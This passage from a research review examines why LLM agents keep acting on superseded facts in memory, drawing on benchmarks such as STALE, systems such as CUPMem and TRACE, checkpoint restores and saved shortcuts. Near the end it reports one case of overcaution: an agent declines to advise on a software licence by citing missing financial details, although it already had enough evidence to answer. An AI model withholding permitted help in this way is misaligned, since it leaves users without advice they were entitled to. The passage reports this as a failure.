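| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 1 / 22 | 3.5 / 0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10 / 0 / 19 | 3 / 1 / 3 | 6.0 |
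| CUPMem | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

The first four systems read the conversation directly, although GPT-4o-mini read a shortened version. The other four are memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini.

Gemini recognised 92% of the changes within one attribute when asked directly, but it accepted the old fact in 70% of requests that presupposed it. A user who hasn't heard about a change is likely to word a request this way.

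A model graded the responses, and people agreed with its grades on 95.8% of a sample of 240. For ordinary requests, every disagreement was over a good answer that the grader had rejected, so those scores are slightly too low. Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the tested model is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland. A traveller could also find a scorpion, so waiting for better evidence isn't obviously irrational.

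Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026, and newer models may do better. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested other models on the harder half of STALE. With ordinary retrieval, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 22% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier averaged 46% on that half, but it was given the whole conversation instead of at most 30 retrieved items, and its answers were scored by a different grader. The gap between the two Gemini models is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

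### The new evidence arrives and changes nothing

LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems on STALE, and Chao and colleagues traced where it went wrong.

| Query | New evidence among the 20 records retrieved | Old evidence ranked first | Wrong answer although the new evidence was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Loaded request | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
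| Ordinary request | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

The search did about equally well for direct questions and loaded requests, but the failure rate was 43 points higher for loaded requests. Most of that difference must therefore arise after retrieval, when the model reads the request. In one case, the model correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but it still supplied neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. The highest-ranked Austin record in that search was in tenth place.

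LightMem could also have caught the conflict earlier, when the new evidence came in. It fetched the three most similar stored entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update, so it acted on about 2% of all the conflicts.

Models that read the whole conversation don't seem to reconcile the two messages in advance either. In two Qwen3.5 models, Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much one piece of text influences the processing of another. The models attended clearly to both the old and new sessions when processing the question, but attended little to the old session when processing the new one. When they responded correctly to ordinary requests, they tended to give the new session relatively more weight. These are correlations from small samples, so they don't establish a cause.

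### CUPMem reviews old facts when new ones arrive

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, moves the decision to the time when facts are written to memory. It files each fact under one of ten domains, such as health or transport, and a narrower slot within that domain. Some slots hold one current value and others hold several.

When the user reports a broken leg, CUPMem records the injury under health and updates any older entry in the same slot. A model then predicts which other slots the injury might affect, here the one for commuting. The program collects the old facts from those slots, adds a few from elsewhere in case the prediction missed something, and asks a model to choose a verdict for each:

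- keep the old fact as current;
- mark it as stale;
- replace it with a new value;
- mark the current value as unknown.

The last verdict is a contraction in the AGM sense, because the agent gives up "the user cycles to work" without adopting another belief about the commute. "Unknown" would also have been a sensible verdict on the health check advice after the port moved.

When CUPMem receives a request, it lists the request's premises, checks them against its verdicts, and blocks any it has marked as stale or unsafe. This explains its scores of 78% and 75% on loaded requests, where no other system exceeded 30%. On ordinary requests, which contain no premise to block, it scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system.

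The model that wrote the answers is probably a large part of the reason. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMem with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 scenarios from the harder half, it responded well to 75% of the ordinary requests and scored 80.6% overall. The reimplementation in the StateGraph study, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash, did much worse.

CUPMem may also depend on its fixed list of domains, which suits everyday personal facts. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* tested CUPMem on patient records. With GPT-5 writing the answers, CUPMem scored 20.4% on the paper's synthetic health conversations. GPT-5 scored 63.2% when it was instead given as much of the raw record as fit in its context window.

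### The agent's own output comes back as evidence

Suppose that on 5 June the agent named port 8000 in an incident report. On 12 June a colleague copies the report to the wiki, and the agent reads it there and stores "billing runs on port 8000" with that day's date. Because the record now looks newer than the engineer's message, a "newest wins" rule makes port 8000 current again, even though the only source for it is the agent's own report.

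MemStrata's accuracy collapsed when Yadav re-added old statements to its memory. Yadav did this deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often agents re-add old statements themselves. They may now have more opportunities to do so, since Mem0 has started storing facts that the agent itself states.

When a model rewrites a summary, it reads its own previous note, so errors in that note can carry over into the new one. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this self-consistency bias. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a longer loop, in which a stored error influences what the agent does and the account of what it did becomes a new memory. Removing the error then requires finding the memories derived from it as well as the original entry.

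Records derived from a superseded fact may not resemble it. An agent that calls port 8000 after the billing service has moved gets no reply and may record "the billing service is down". Correcting the port doesn't change that record, because it has a different key. Liao and colleagues call the general pattern self-reinforcing error, in which the agent acts on a stored conclusion and so produces observations that seem to confirm it.

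Doyle's ban on circular support is the right remedy in principle. A record based only on the agent's earlier output should not count as new evidence about the port. The store can apply this rule only if the text is labeled with its author, and a copy on a wiki page may have lost that label.

### A saved shortcut outlives its facts

Agents also save finished work as shortcuts, such as cached answers or skills that replace several steps of reasoning with one. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Steps into One* that verified shortcuts raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 37.9% to 64.8% on questions about facts that changed during the test, and reduced the number of calls to the model. But a shortcut that doesn't read from the store keeps giving its old answer after the store has changed.

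Many systems keep or drop a shortcut by counting its successes and failures equally. Suppose a shortcut fails 5% of the time while its facts hold and 25% of the time after some of them change. If each failure adds 1 to the evidence against it and each success subtracts 1, the average change per use after the facts have changed is

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

The shortcut now fails five times as often, but the evidence against it is still shrinking. Zhou and colleagues derive the weight of a failure from the two failure rates. With rates of 5% before the facts change and 25% afterwards, one failure counts as much as about seven successes. The average change in the evidence is then 0.05 × 7 − 0.95 = −0.6 before the facts change and 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = +1 afterwards, so the evidence starts to build only once the shortcut has become less reliable.

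A plain tally of successes and failures is slow to remove a saved shortcut, even one that now fails every time. If a saved health check for port 8000 has succeeded 500 times, a rule that drops it when failures equal successes will keep it until it has failed 500 times. At one check a minute, that takes more than eight hours.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with counters modelled on two agent systems, ExpeL and ACE. Across five models, the counters produced 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as their method. The method needs a reliable way to tell whether each answer was right, such as a unit test or a health check. A summary of a user's preferences doesn't come with one.

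### An old checkpoint is restored

Restoring a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an agent's state, can bring back a superseded fact. If a port number changes after 31 May, and an operator restores the 31 May copy when a disk fails on 12 June, the store again lists the old port, 8000, with no end date. The restore removes both the new port and the mark that would have excluded the old record, so the store contains no contradiction. An operator can avoid this by keeping the log of accepted messages outside the checkpoint and, after a restore, rerunning the entries logged since the checkpoint.

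Xiong and colleagues studied a similar case, in which one agent leaves a team, the other four keep working, and the first returns with its old memory. They adapted the harder half of STALE so that the agent left after seeing the old fact and returned after the last session.

| What the returning agent receives | Qwen3.5-122B | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its old checkpoint | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
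| An empty memory | 15.8% | 8.8% | 16.1% |
| Retrieved records, old and new together | 28.3% | 70.3% | 22.1% |
| Records filtered by MemStrata's rule | 28.7% | 64.8% | 26.0% |
| Records that TRACE has checked | 52.3% | 88.8% | 54.4% |

An agent restored to its old checkpoint hasn't seen the change, so the test's design almost guarantees its low score. An agent with an empty memory scored higher than the restored agent with all three models, which is more informative.

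MemStrata's rule raised scores by 0.3 points with Qwen and 4.0 with DeepSeek, but lowered them by 5.5 with Gemini. This fits the rule's design, which retires a record only when a new value arrives for the same key. In one scenario, a user who was always asleep by 10:30pm takes an evening job at a bookstore. Bedtime and employer have different keys, so the rule doesn't retire the old bedtime record. The comparison used a reimplementation, and Xiong and colleagues left out some of its detailed results because of inconsistent data, so the small differences are weak evidence.

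TRACE, the paper's own system, first removes records that have an explicit replacement. A model then proposes later events that might undermine each remaining record, and a second model call checks each pair of event and record. With Qwen, this check accepted 385 of 5,610 proposed pairs. The surviving records must also pass checks on dates, permissions, relevance and sources. If the records that pass don't cover the agent's open tasks, the agent starts with an empty memory or waits.

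Superseded facts can also return through the agent's private notes. TRACE normally readmits a private note only if the shared record behind it has passed the checks. Without that condition, Qwen's score fell from 52.3% to 42.0%.

Another test shows why the newest record shouldn't always override older ones either. The returning agent had started with the right answer, but its teammates had promoted a wrong one while it was away. With DeepSeek, agents restored to their old checkpoint gave the right final answer 99.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for agents with TRACE and 52.5% for agents with MemStrata's rule.

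### What the defences gain and cost

When a change is explicit, filtering out superseded records before the search gives the most benefit for the effort. In Yadav's tests, it removed nearly all stale answers. *TEPA* (2026) found a similar benefit on the shortest FactConsolidation history, where accuracy was 89.0% when the system revoked replaced facts and 63.0% when it didn't. A simple cache that kept only the last value for each key also scored 89.0%, so the more elaborate system was no more accurate on these clean updates.

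A filter still has to detect when two records share a key. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) links each retired fact to its replacement and keeps the original observations, so a wrong decision can be undone. But its matching ignores only differences in capitalisation and white space, so it would treat "billing-svc" and "billing service" as different subjects. Designers should also check that the filter runs, since Graphiti's was off by default.

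Marking old facts and leaving them in view adds only a few tokens per record, but the benefit varies. Dates removed most of the harm in Murshed's test, which used true facts and a larger Qwen2.5 model than Poikarayil and colleagues tested. Their smaller model often chose the obsolete value even though its prompt explained the order. *StateFuse* (2026) shows the agent both sides of an unresolved conflict and lets it decline to answer. This was safer than choosing a side before anyone had checked, but it produced fewer answers.

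A system can instead check the premises of an answer after drafting it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) presents StateAuditor, which lists what the draft and the question assume about the user, compares each assumption with the dated memories, and rewrites the draft if one is stale. It was far worse at finding stale premises on open-ended requests, because the draft relied on the old fact without stating it. For example, this method can catch an outdated "8000" in a health check script, but not an outdated assumption in a plan that merely leaves enough time for a bike ride.

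An agent may also be able to check only some of its notes. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits notes that link correctly to their sources, but a newer record has replaced one of those sources. The agent sees the correction only if it uses one of its limited requests on that note, and the note reads the same whether or not it is stale.

Reviewing memory at writing time helps most with implicit conflicts, but it is also the most expensive approach. STAM, the clinical paper's system, found 53.9% of the superseded pairs in one set of health records, compared with 28.6% for fixed rules, but still missed nearly half. On STALE, CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario and LightMem about $0.02. The token counts below come from Xiong and colleagues' 60 scenarios.

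| Defence | Measured benefit | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before retrieval | Stale answers down from 15–40% to 0–3% (Yadav) | Finding the key of each fact when writing | Little or no gain on implicit conflicts |
| Mark or date old facts | Accuracy up from 55.8% to 95.9% (Murshed) | A few tokens per record | Depends on the model that reads the marks |
| Check premises when the agent returns | 33.3% to 58.9% on implicit conflicts (TRACE) | 2.3 times the tokens of plain retrieval | No consistent gain on explicit changes |
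| Review old facts when writing | 33.3% to 80.6% on implicit conflicts (CUPMem) | 9 times the tokens of plain retrieval | Poor results on clinical records |

The benefits were measured in different tests, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. For an agent that looks after servers, a filter on keyed facts is worth having everywhere. A review at writing time is easier to justify for changes with many consequences, such as moving a service to another machine, than for every message.

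### A consistent view can still give inconsistent answers

In Du's formula, the agent's answer depends on the request, the search and the model as well as the current view, so even a consistent and correct view doesn't determine the answer. Two requests about the same fact may retrieve different records, and the formula doesn't require the answers to agree.

Xiong and colleagues counted the scenarios in which a system handled all three STALE queries correctly. CUPMem with Qwen passed 82% of the direct questions, 85% of the loaded requests and 75% of the ordinary requests, but it passed all three in only 63% of scenarios. In the other 37%, the agent either failed every query or, with the same memory, acted on the new state in some responses but not in others.

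In one of TRACE's failures, the memory was correct throughout. A user had stopped carrying personal devices and now borrowed whichever tablet was available. TRACE retired the old record about the user's own devices and retrieved the new one, and the agent answered the first two queries correctly. The user then asked about a discounted software licence tied to one machine. The agent declined to advise, citing missing details about the user's finances and subscriptions, although the borrowed tablets were reason enough to advise against it.

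Small error rates also compound over a long job. If each of 20 actions independently has a 95% chance of matching the current view, the chance that all of them match is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. When an action has a fixed format, ordinary code can compare the port in the request with the port in the current view and block the call if they differ. Free text has no single field for the code to compare.
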